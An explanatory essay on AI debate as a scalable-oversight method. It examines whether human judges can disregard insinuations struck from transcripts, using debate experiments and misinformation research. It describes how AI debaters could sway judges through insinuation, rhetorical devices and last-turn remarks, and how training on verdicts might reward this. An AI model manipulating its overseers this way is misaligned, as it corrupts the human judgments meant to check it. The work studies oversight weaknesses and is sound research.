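# Whether human judges of AI debates can disregard insinuations struck from the transcript

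## How an AI debate is judged and what striking a remark means

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers can train the two systems on the judge's verdicts, which strengthens whatever arguments win, so if unfair remarks win debates, the systems will learn to make them.

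Trial judges have long struck improper remarks from the record and told juries to disregard them. Someone running an AI debate could do the same, but the question is whether the human judges would then disregard the remark. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how much a remark still influences judges after it is struck from an AI debate, so much of the evidence has to come from mock trials and research on corrected misinformation.

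### The game and its judge

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so it is ahead until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge decides from this one line of argument, without seeing a full list of considerations such as beaches, prices and the weather in February, on the theory that each debater would have attacked any weaker point it could find.

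The theoretical case for debate models the human judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Alone, H can settle only fairly easy questions. If one AI system may offer a solution x for H to check, H can settle any question of the form "there is an x that H accepts". With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every objection y, H still accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy only. It also assumes that H is a fixed procedure that rules correctly on the last small point in dispute,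 and a person who gives weight to something outside that point doesn't fit this assumption.

Current experiments follow this outline but set more specific rules. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and gave each three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round and saw only the earlier rounds, because speaking second may give a debater an advantage. Experimenters also usually assign the answers, whereas in the 2018 proposal the debaters choose their own and may choose the same one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debates with assigned answers and an "open" version in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Their debaters also reasoned in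 private before each statement, and the judge saw only the statement.

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, the judge may ask it questions, and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They gave the consultant the wrong answer half of the time and doubled its length limit, so that the judge had as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. In that worst case, the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, so they teach the model merely to sound truthful.

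### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the outputs that scored higher. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows the simplest way to turn a judge's verdicts into scores, though its judge is a weaker AI model, not a person. One side solves a mathematics problem and the other criticizes the solution. The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times. If six verdicts favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

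Michael and colleagues used human debaters and judges, and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A debater who moves the judge from 50 to 60 percent improves their score from −1 to about −0.74. Both schemes reward this movement regardless of what caused it.

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model, a reward predictor, to imitate them and judge most debates. Each human verdict then affects more than its own debate. If a remark that the rules exclude has swayed some of the human verdicts, the predictor is trained on those verdicts as examples of good judging.

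### Why a lie is supposed to lose

AI debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

"AI safety via debate" explains the reasoning with a game about a photograph that only the debaters can see. One debater truthfully says it shows a cat, and the other says it shows a dog. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says that it contains the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it, and the disagreement narrows to a single pixel, which the honest debater may reveal to the judge. The method needs that last step because the argument has to reach a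 fact that the judge can check and nobody can fake.

Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the assumption holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Under the rules Irving and colleagues had already proposed, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, but they worried that a judge who had watched a debater lose a minor point might still believe an emotionally convincing point from the same debater. They suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it.

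Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine learning alone could not settle whether people are good enough judges, and that answering the question required experiments on people. Since the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, they proposed that people play the debaters too. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the errors of judges above a certain level of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it. They also asked whether restricting what debaters may say would make debates easier to judge. They guessed that calm, factual statements might help, but allowed that the opposite could be true. Human debaters are no longer needed, as the debates of Carro and colleagues show, but the questions about the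 judge remain.

### A remark that is not a lie

In an invented example, two debaters argue over whether a lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1924 or 1931. They can read the keeper's two-page report and a supplier's invoice. The judge sees only short quotations from these documents, which software has matched word for word against the originals.

Debater A argues for 1924 and quotes the first page of the report: "Lit the electric lamp for the first time, 3 May 1924." Debater B argues for 1931 and quotes an invoice from that year for "one electric lamp, with fitting". A replies that lamps wear out and that the invoice is for a replacement. B writes in its last turn: "The keeper's report has two pages. One wonders why my opponent avoids the second page."

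The second page lists coal and paint. A is right about the date, and B's remark is an insinuation because it suggests a damaging conclusion without asserting it.

If B had lied and written that the second page dates the lamp to 1931, the judge would have had good reason to doubt the claim without a quotation, because B could have proved it with a short one. In the actual remark, B states only that A has not quoted the second page, which is true. B makes no claim about what the page contains, so the lack of a quotation gives the judge no reason for doubt. The judge is left to infer what the page contains and cannot open the report to check.

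Even if A had a turn left to reply, "There is nothing on that page" would be hard to prove because the claim covers a whole page and debaters can quote only limited text. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 characters of certified quotation per turn, far less than a full page. Here A has no turn left. When both sides write simultaneously, neither debater can answer what the other writes in the final round.

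A careful judge might see through this, because B can also read the second page and would surely have quoted anything useful on it. The remark could even count against B. But there is some reason to doubt that people reason this way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical devices shifted human verdicts towards the side using them. The debaters in that study had instructions not to fabricate facts or bring in outside evidence, and B's remark would comply with both.

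A rule of strict honesty would not catch an insinuation either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters bound to accurate statements still choose which true things to present, how to frame them and in what order. Its analysis is mathematical and concerns debaters that pursue a side aim while the verdict stays correct, so it does not show that insinuations win debates. It does show how much freedom debaters keep after a protocol has excluded false claims. An insinuation also gives even a diligent judge nothing to verify, and a finding about AI judges suggests that this matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairings of debater and judge on code and logic puzzles. Debate helped in the three where the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In the other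 two, the judge treated them as testimony to summarize.

A screener, the person or system that rules on whether a remark is improper, can recognize this kind of remark without knowing when the lighthouse changed its lamp, because the remark would be just as improper if 1931 were the right answer.

### Three kinds of strike

Striking a remark means ruling that it does not count. How this affects the judge depends on what happens to the remark's text and when.

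In a visible strike, the words stay in the transcript, perhaps with a line through them, and the judge is told to disregard them and decide as if B had never mentioned the second page. Alternatively, the screener deletes the sentence after the judge has read it, though the judge still remembers it. Or the screener deletes the sentence from B's last turn before the judge reads it, so the judge never sees it.

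The judge is asked to forget a remark only when it is visibly struck or when it is deleted after being read. Forgetting may be harder in one case than in the other. A visibly struck remark stays on the page and reminds the judge of the accusation at every rereading, but it also shows exactly what to disregard. Deleting the remark removes the reminder, but the judge can then no longer check which part of their impression came from it.

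*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses the closest thing to a visible strike among the debate designs discussed here. When a debater's quotation does not match the source text, the software marks it as unverified but leaves it in place, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Unlike a strike, the mark appears at the same time as the quotation, so the judge never has to take back a belief already formed.

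A remark can be deleted before the judge reads it only if there is a gap between writing and display, and several formats already have one. Michael and colleagues showed judges the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate whose finished transcript went to several further judges, and they also printed a pruned version without the tangents. A screener could work at either point. Deleting the remark may not be enough if the opponent has already replied. Suppose B had made the remark a turn earlier and A had answered that the second page lists coal and paint. If only B's sentence were deleted, the judge would infer from A's answer that somebody had raised the second page.

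### Measuring what a strike removes

Two quantities describe what a remark does and what a strike undoes. Both compare a side's chance of winning with its chance in the same debate without the remark. The exposure effect, E, is the gain from a remark that is left standing:

E = P(side wins, remark shown) − P(side wins, remark never present)

The residual influence, R, is the gain that survives the strike:

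R = P(side wins, remark struck) − P(side wins, remark never present)

The share of the effect that the strike removes is 1 − R/E.

Suppose three large groups of judges read the lighthouse debate. B wins 50 percent of the verdicts from judges whose transcript never contained the remark, 60 percent from those who read it and hear no ruling, and 56 percent from those who read it and then learn that it is struck. The debate and these figures are invented. The remark's full effect, E, is 10 percentage points, and the effect remaining after the strike, R, is 6, so the strike has removed 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent, of the effect. If a developer rewarded debaters by their share of the verdicts, the remark would increase B's reward by 0.10 if it stood and by 0.06 if it were struck, unless the ruling carried a penalty.

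All three groups are necessary. An experimenter who compared only the 60 percent with the 56 would see that the strike did something, and might report that judges follow the instruction even though most of the remark's influence remained. Without the group that reads the remark with no ruling, a residual influence near zero could mean either that judges disregarded the remark or that it never influenced anyone. The share removed is undefined when E is zero and varies widely by chance when E is small.

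E and R concern who wins, regardless of who is right. In the example, B defends the wrong date, so every point B gains is a point of accuracy lost. The same remark from A would have raised accuracy for an equally bad reason. A related problem in comparing debaters is that some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run each match twice with the answers swapped and average the two win rates. Liu and colleagues gave their rhetorical devices sometimes to the side with the true answer and sometimes to the other. An estimate of E or R for insinuations in general likewise needs insinuations from both sides.

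If a remark is deleted before the judges read the transcript, R is zero by construction, as long as the rest of the transcript is what it would have been without the remark. After the other two kinds of strike, R can take any value, including a negative one. If only 47 percent of the judges decided for B after the strike, R would be −3 points and the formula would give a share removed of 130 percent. This is called overcorrection, and it means the judges have held the remark against B, perhaps as a sign of a weak case or of bad faith, so they have not disregarded it either. In the lighthouse debate, overcorrection would move votes towards the right answer, but if the right answer had been 1931, B would have lost votes that its evidence deserved.

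## What experiments show about human judges of AI debates

Researchers can measure how hearing an insinuation affects judges by comparing verdicts on the same debate with and without the remark, and nobody has to rule on it or strike it from the transcript. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for four rhetorical devices other than insinuation and found that each moved verdicts towards the side that used it. Several other experiments have found that AI debate makes people's answers more accurate. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns the effect of rhetoric within a debate and the second concerns the effect of debate itself.

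### Rewriting one side of a detective debate

Liu and colleagues built their debates on four short detective stories with published solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debate had six turns. Each side first recounted the facts that suited it, then made its accusation, then answered the other side's. The judges saw only these turns, not the story.

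In one of the stories, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. The thief is a guest, Fiona Duncan, and the best evidence against her is that her pointed heels leave marks in carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, visited the restroom near the bedroom and wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story and then altered it in 16 ways, which gave 68 debates in all. In every altered debate, one side's accusation and rebuttal used one of four devices:

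- **Anchoring.** The debater picks one fact from its opening and keeps returning to it as the standard for weighing everything else.
- **Fallacies.** The debater reasons badly in one of seven ways, for example by attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim or by pretending that only two explanations exist.
- **Jargon.** The debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms, so that a witness's slip becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
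- **Verbosity.** The debater gives a longer argument, with one more reason and the facts behind it.

Verbosity differs from the other items on this list because a judge who shifts towards the longer argument isn't necessarily making a mistake. An extra reason backed by facts is evidence, and a careful judge should give it some weight.

In half of the altered debates, the side accusing the culprit used the device, and in the other half, the side accusing the innocent suspect did. The other side's turns were the same as in the plain debate, so differences in those turns could not affect the comparison. But this also meant that the opponent never answered the device, although the method relies on such answers. B's last-turn remark in the lighthouse debate also went unanswered.

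The judges came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judged one debate and received $4.50, plus 50 cents for picking the side that accused the real culprit. Of the 400 who finished, the researchers excluded two who could not say what had happened in the story and 29 who had read faster than 400 words a minute. That left 369 judges, of whom 72 had read a plain debate and 297 an altered one.

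### A shift of 8.6 points, on average

Call the debater who speaks first side A and the other side B. For each judge, let Y be 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. Let X be +1 if A used a device, −1 if B did, and 0 if neither did. Liu and colleagues fitted the model

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The number α sets A's chances in a plain debate, and β is the distance that a device moves the log-odds towards the side using it. They estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. Converted back to probabilities, this means that 69.3 percent of judges choose A when A uses a device and 52.0 percent do when B uses one. Moving the device from B to A covers two steps, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to +1, so the researchers halved the difference. The result is a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with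 a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = .002).

The shares of judges who actually chose A tell a less even story:

| Debate | Judges | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| Device used by side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Device used by side B | 149 | 49.7% |

An exposure effect should be measured against the plain debates. By that measure, the devices raised side B's share by 21.1 points when B used them and lowered side A's by 3.9 points when A used them. The average is again 8.6, but only the side that spoke second visibly benefited. The model cannot represent this because it assumes that a device is equally strong on either side. It therefore puts A's share in the plain debates at 61.0 percent, when the actual figure was 70.8. Chance could explain the mismatch, since with only 72 judges the actual figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Or a device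 may work best when it comes last, since side B's rebuttal was the last thing the judge read before deciding. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. If the second is right, a debater could make an insinuation more effective by saving it for the end.

No single device had a statistically significant effect:

| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
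| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only 72 to 76 judges saw each device, which is too few to detect a shift of this size. The four estimates are also too imprecise to rank (p = .956 for a difference among them), so the data support only a claim about the four devices together. Verbosity, the only device that added evidence, has the largest estimate, so it may account for part of the pooled figure.

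The pooled figure of 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of such devices when a debater uses them without testing them first. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed every altered debate to six AI models acting as judges. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. But training a debater on verdicts would select for effective devices in the same way and for much longer, so the figure might be too low for trained debaters. Liu and colleagues did not test this, since they instructed their debaters to use the devices and did not train them to win.

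The study also used only four stories. The calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent, so its interval allows for differences between judges but not for the possibility that four other stories would have given a different result.

The devices did not include insinuation. The most similar were some of the fallacies, such as dismissing evidence because of its source, but even there the debater asserts something the judge can examine. People might resist an unstated claim less than one they can see, or they might give it less weight, and the 8.6-point figure doesn't show which.

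### Judges who named the manipulated side

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence them. In the altered debates, 55.2 percent of judges reported noticing bias, compared with 48.6 percent in the plain debates, where the researchers had added none. When asked which side was more biased, 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates (30 percent) named the manipulated side, and 33 (11 percent) also recognized the device.

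Those 88 judges chose the manipulated side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges (p = .014). Because the two sides used devices about equally often, the manipulated side would have won about half of the verdicts if the devices had no effect. One possible explanation is that people who spot a device can ignore it. If noticing were enough, strikes should work well, because a strike points out the remark to every judge.

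The data do not establish that noticing the device protects a judge, because the researchers did not control who noticed and asked only after the verdict. A judge who has just decided against a side has a reason to call it biased. Of the judges who had rejected the manipulated side, 37 percent later named it as the more biased one, compared with 24 percent of those who had chosen it. Judges who were merely justifying their verdicts would produce this pattern even if none of them had noticed the manipulation. The high rate of false alarms in the plain debates suggests that many were guessing. It is also possible that careful readers are better at both noticing devices and resisting them. To find out whether noticing protects a judge, an experimenter would have to tell a randomly chosen group of judges about the device before they decide.

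In the same study, judges who named the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit than those who did not (52 percent against 51). Judges who said they knew the device well followed it as often as those who did not. The odds of choosing the manipulated side rose by 19 percent with each point of the judge's confidence on a seven-point scale (p = .048).

In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges whose written explanations relied on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, identified the thief. Only two of the 13 who relied on opportunity did, and many of the others focused on the colonel's large pockets, which show only that he could have hidden a necklace. Across all four stories, though, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater 69 percent of the time, so relying on it did not protect them from the devices.

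### Speaking first

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than any device. Judges found the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second (p < .001). The gap was wider in the plain debates, 75 percent versus 32 percent.

Liu and colleagues write that they balanced the speaking order so that it would not be confounded with anything else, but four stories are too few to balance it well. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The 22-point gap is therefore also a gap between two pairs of stories, and accuracy varied widely by story, from 29 to 72 percent.

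Still, the second pair does not look harder. Readers voting on the website that publishes the stories favoured a guilty verdict for the culprits at least as strongly in the second pair as in the first. The six AI models, given the plain debates, also did better on the second pair. So the order may have affected people, or the generated debates may have favoured the innocent suspect in a way that only people responded to. Running each story in both orders would have distinguished these explanations.

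The judges of the plain debates chose the first speaker 71 percent of the time and the culprit 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance with two suspects. The devices therefore acted on people whom the evidence had left undecided, and undecided people are presumably the easiest to sway.

### Debates that corrected the judge

Early trials with debates of only one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text they could not read. In 2023, Michael and colleagues held longer debates and let the debaters quote from the hidden text. Their human judges reached 84 percent accuracy with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems. People who read those debates answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the text nor a debate.

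Judges in these experiments knew nothing about the text beforehand. In practice, judges often already have an opinion, and two later studies examined how debate affects it.

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two AI systems and chose again. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, and in some experiments judges discussed the debate in groups. The main comparison between debate and consultancy for single judges involved 172 participants.

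Among the 92 people who read a debate on a question they had already answered, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028). Among the 80 who questioned a lone consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

The debate group's gain could be partly chance, because the group started below 50 percent and people who simply guessed again would have drifted back up towards it. The final score, 53 right out of 92, is also not clearly better than guessing. The evidence for a real effect is that people who started out wrong changed their answers more often than people who started out right. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer (35 percent), while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one (11 percent). People guessing again would have switched at about the same rate whether they had started out right or wrong. That happened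 in consultancy, where 16 of the 39 who began wrong changed their answers (41 percent), and so did 18 of the 41 who began right (44 percent). The consultant changed more minds than the debate did, but with no tendency towards the truth. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4 percent, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result is equally consistent with no benefit.

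Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific factual claims about the disease. The debaters could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies.

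Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. The abstract instead reports debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much an opponent helps the judge. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, 60 percent gave up the right answer. In debates, where someone also always argues for the wrong answer, only about 13 percent did. Debates also differ from consultancies in that half of the speeches support the right answer, but supplying those speeches is largely the opponent's role. This matters for insinuation because a remark made in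 the last turn of a debate goes unanswered, much like everything a consultant says.

### Why debate can help and still be open to manipulation

Carro et al. and Rahman et al. asked whether people judge better after a debate than before it or after hearing a single adviser. Liu et al. asked whether changing one side's style changes the outcome of the same debate. Debate could make judges more accurate even if a debater's style still biases their verdicts.

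Studies that measure only accuracy can easily miss this sort of influence. In the detective debates, 51 percent of judges found the culprit when neither side used a device, and 52 percent did when one side used one. The devices helped the true side about as often as the false one, so their effects on accuracy cancelled out. The influence appears only when one counts how often the side using a device wins. The debate experiments that report gains in accuracy may also contain such influences, which their averages would not reveal.

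Those debates may also have contained little manipulation. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models search the transcripts for known methods of persuasion. Both models found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, while appeals to empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare. The debaters were instructed to argue for a side, but they had not been rewarded in training for swaying this kind of judge. That will change if AI debate becomes a training method, and the gains measured so far come from debaters without such training.

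A device should also do more harm when the evidence is weaker and the debate leaves the judge unsure. Suppose, for illustration, that any device shifts the log-odds by 0.366, as in the detective stories, though nobody has tested this. If the wrong side used a device in a debate that judges get right 57.6 percent of the time, accuracy would drop to about 49 percent, which would wipe out most of the gain that Carro and colleagues found. In a debate that judges get right 88 percent of the time, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, accuracy would drop only to about 84 percent. The hard questions for which Irving and colleagues designed the debate method may often leave judges unsure.

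A developer could try to limit the damage by discarding verdicts from hesitant judges, and results from Carro and colleagues give this some support. Across their debates, 61 percent of answers were right, compared with 74 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. Confidence seems to be a useful filter when the debaters argue from evidence, but it may fail when one of them uses a device.

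### No experiment has yet struck a remark

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how human verdicts change when a remark in an AI debate is struck, redacted or subject to a sustained objection. Carro and colleagues review earlier work on debate in a paper from that month and mention no such experiment. There is therefore no direct estimate of how much insinuations, or any other remarks, still influence judges after being struck.

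Liu and colleagues included two of the three groups needed to estimate how well judges can disregard a struck insinuation. The third group would read the rhetorical device and then be told, before deciding, that it does not count.

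## How an insinuation takes hold and why retracting it does not undo it

Psychologists who study misinformation have often included the group that Liu and colleagues left out. They give people a false report, tell some of them it was false, and check whether it still affects their answers. It often does, though the strength of the effect varies widely between studies. Most of these reports state the false claim outright, whereas an insinuation leaves the reader to infer it. By the time a screener strikes the remark, the judge may therefore hold a belief that no sentence in the transcript expresses.

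### The reader supplies the accusation

Listeners routinely understand more than a speaker says. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) by supposing that people expect one another to cooperate, for instance by saying what is relevant. When a remark seems irrelevant, the listener looks for an unstated meaning that would make it relevant, which Grice called a conversational implicature. In the lighthouse debate, the existence of a second page in the keeper's report matters only if that page bears on the date of the lamp. A judge who assumes that B had a reason for mentioning it concludes that the page does bear on the date, and that A knows this. B can also withdraw the implication without self-contradiction ("I only observed that nobody had quoted the page"), but could not do so after asserting it outright.

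Research on leading questions suggests that people assume B had a good reason, though a judge who kept in mind that debaters are opponents might refuse to. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argued in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers who hear a leading question infer that the questioner had evidence for asking it. They then treat the question itself as "conjectural evidence" for whatever it implies.

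A news story can have this effect without a question in it. *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Connor Desai, 2018) retells a case in which a television station reported that a family had been found dead at home after eating at a Chinese restaurant. The station never said that the food was to blame. A few days later, it reported that a faulty furnace had killed the family and that the restaurant had closed.

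In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff, Kerker and Beattie showed people newspaper headlines containing an accusation of wrongdoing, a question about whether the person had done wrong, or a denial. The questions damaged readers' impressions of the person, and the denials did too, though less. The researchers also varied how trustworthy the newspaper was, which Connor Desai reports changed how far people believed a direct accusation but had less effect on innuendo. Readers may discount an assertion when they distrust its source, but discount a conclusion less when they reached it themselves. If judges do the same, knowing that B is rewarded for winning would protect them better against B's claims than against B's hints.

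In court, a lawyer can insinuate by asking a question that takes a damaging fact for granted. Kassin, Williams and Saunders tested such questions in *Dirty Tricks of Cross-Examination* (1990). They gave 105 people a rape trial to read, in which the cross-examining lawyer asked either the victim or an expert witness a question that implied something bad about that witness's reputation. The witness admitted it or denied it, or the witness's lawyer objected. The question lowered ratings of the expert's credibility, even when the expert denied the implication or the trial judge sustained the objection, but it did not affect ratings of the victim's credibility.

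A sustained objection resembles a visible strike, because people take in the question and then learn that the lawyer should not have asked it. The experiment is therefore some of the most direct evidence that an insinuation can outlast a ruling against it. But its 105 participants were divided among at least six versions of the trial, and groups of 18 or fewer are too small to show why the expert lost credibility and the victim did not. Doubting one witness also does not necessarily change a verdict.

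### How the conclusion joins the story

People can later mistake their own conclusions for something they were told. In an experiment by Pennington and Hastie (1988), which Connor Desai describes, participants read the evidence in a criminal case, chose a verdict, and then tried to recognize which sentences they had read. Some of the test sentences described plausible events that were not in the evidence. Participants were more likely to falsely recognize these sentences when the events fit their verdict.

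The wording of a question can alter memory as well. Loftus (1989) describes an experiment in which students watched slides of a car approaching an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign. They were later asked a question that presupposed one of the signs. Afterwards, 75 percent picked the correct slide if the question had presupposed the sign they saw, but only 41 percent did if it had presupposed the other one. A judge who has concluded that the second page helps B might likewise come to remember B saying so. Striking one sentence would then leave the judge with a "fact" that seems to come from elsewhere in the debate.

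*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, contains the best-known demonstration of what happens after a retraction. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time, without being able to turn back. An early message reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet. Some participants read a correction immediately afterwards, saying that the closet had been empty, and others read it several messages later. A control group never read about the paint or the gas. Everyone then answered open questions about facts in the messages and questions that required inference, such as why the fire was so intense.

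Both corrected groups relied on the paint and gas in their answers more than the control group did, and correcting the claim early helped no more than correcting it late. Most participants could recall the correction. Johnson and Seifert named this the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information in their reasoning after it has been retracted. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) report in *Some misinformation is more easily countered* that, in later experiments of this kind, a correction typically halves the number of answers that rely on the false claim.

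In the terms defined earlier, halving would mean that R is about half of E. But the outcome here is a count of mentions in written answers, while a judge in an AI debate picks one of two answers. Someone might mention gas cylinders when asked about the smoke and still choose "cause unknown" if that were an option. Connor Desai also notes that people reasonably expect a text to contain the answers to a comprehension test, so if the retracted cause is the only one the text offers, they may name it just to have something to write.

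### A missing explanation or a missing memory

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read and revise it with each message. Retracting the cause leaves a gap in the model. People prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one, so they keep using the retracted cause. The main evidence is that corrections work better when they supply a replacement cause. For example, readers of the warehouse story mention the paint and gas less if they learn that investigators found materials for arson.

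The same thing happens with innuendo about a person. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler gave a broadly representative sample of Americans news dispatches about a fictional Alaska state senator who resigned amid hints of misconduct. The hints lowered his ratings. In advice to journalists based on this research, they write that offering another explanation for an event displaces a false explanation more effectively than denying it.

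The rival explanation is that readers store both the false claim and its correction in memory, but fail to suppress the false claim when a question about the fire brings it to mind. On this view, as the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains, some information comes to mind automatically and some takes a deliberate search. If the false claim comes to mind automatically and the search for the correction fails, the false claim affects the answer. Distraction makes the search more likely to fail.

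Findings by Connor Desai suggest that memory plays a part. Some participants read the false claim only in the message that corrected it. They referred to it about as often as people who had first read it as fact and later read the correction. The first group had no earlier account of the fire for the correction to damage, so a gap in the account can hardly be the whole explanation. The result also means that a ruling that repeats an insinuation to strike it could introduce it to a judge who had missed it.

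Both explanations may be right, since a reader can have a gap to fill and also recall the correction too late. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019), which combines the results of many studies, gives some support to each. It found that corrections work better when they are coherent, as the gap explanation predicts. They work worse when people have met the misinformation several times or when time has passed before the correction, as would be expected if memory were the problem. *The role of discomfort in the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Susmann and Wegener, 2021) adds a possible motive, which is that continuing to believe the original claim can relieve the discomfort caused by a retraction.

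The two explanations imply different weaknesses in striking remarks from an AI debate. If judges fail to disregard a struck remark because they don't recall the ruling, a visible strike should help, since the mark stays beside the remark while they decide. Many of the experiments on news reports prevented participants from looking back, so participants had to rely on memory more than a judge with a transcript would.

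If the problem is a gap in the judge's explanation, keeping the ruling in view does little to help. B's remark offered an explanation for why A quoted only the first page. After the strike, A has still quoted only the first page, and the judge has no other explanation for that. A note that the second page lists coal and paint would supply one, as the arson evidence did, but a screener who rules only on the remark's form doesn't have that information.

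### When the damaging claim was only implied

Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, made the comparison most relevant to a struck insinuation. In their first experiment, 357 students read 13 short bulletins about jewellery stolen from a couple's house while they were on holiday. In the explicit version, police suspected the couple's son. The implied version left out that suspicion but gave readers grounds to form it themselves. It said that the parents had asked their son to check on the house and, as Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports, that he was paying off gambling debts. A third version mentioned only that the couple had a son.

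About half of the students then read that the son had been out of town and could not have committed the theft. After 20 minutes of unrelated tasks, all the students answered nine questions about facts and nine that required inference, such as how the thief had opened the locked drawer.

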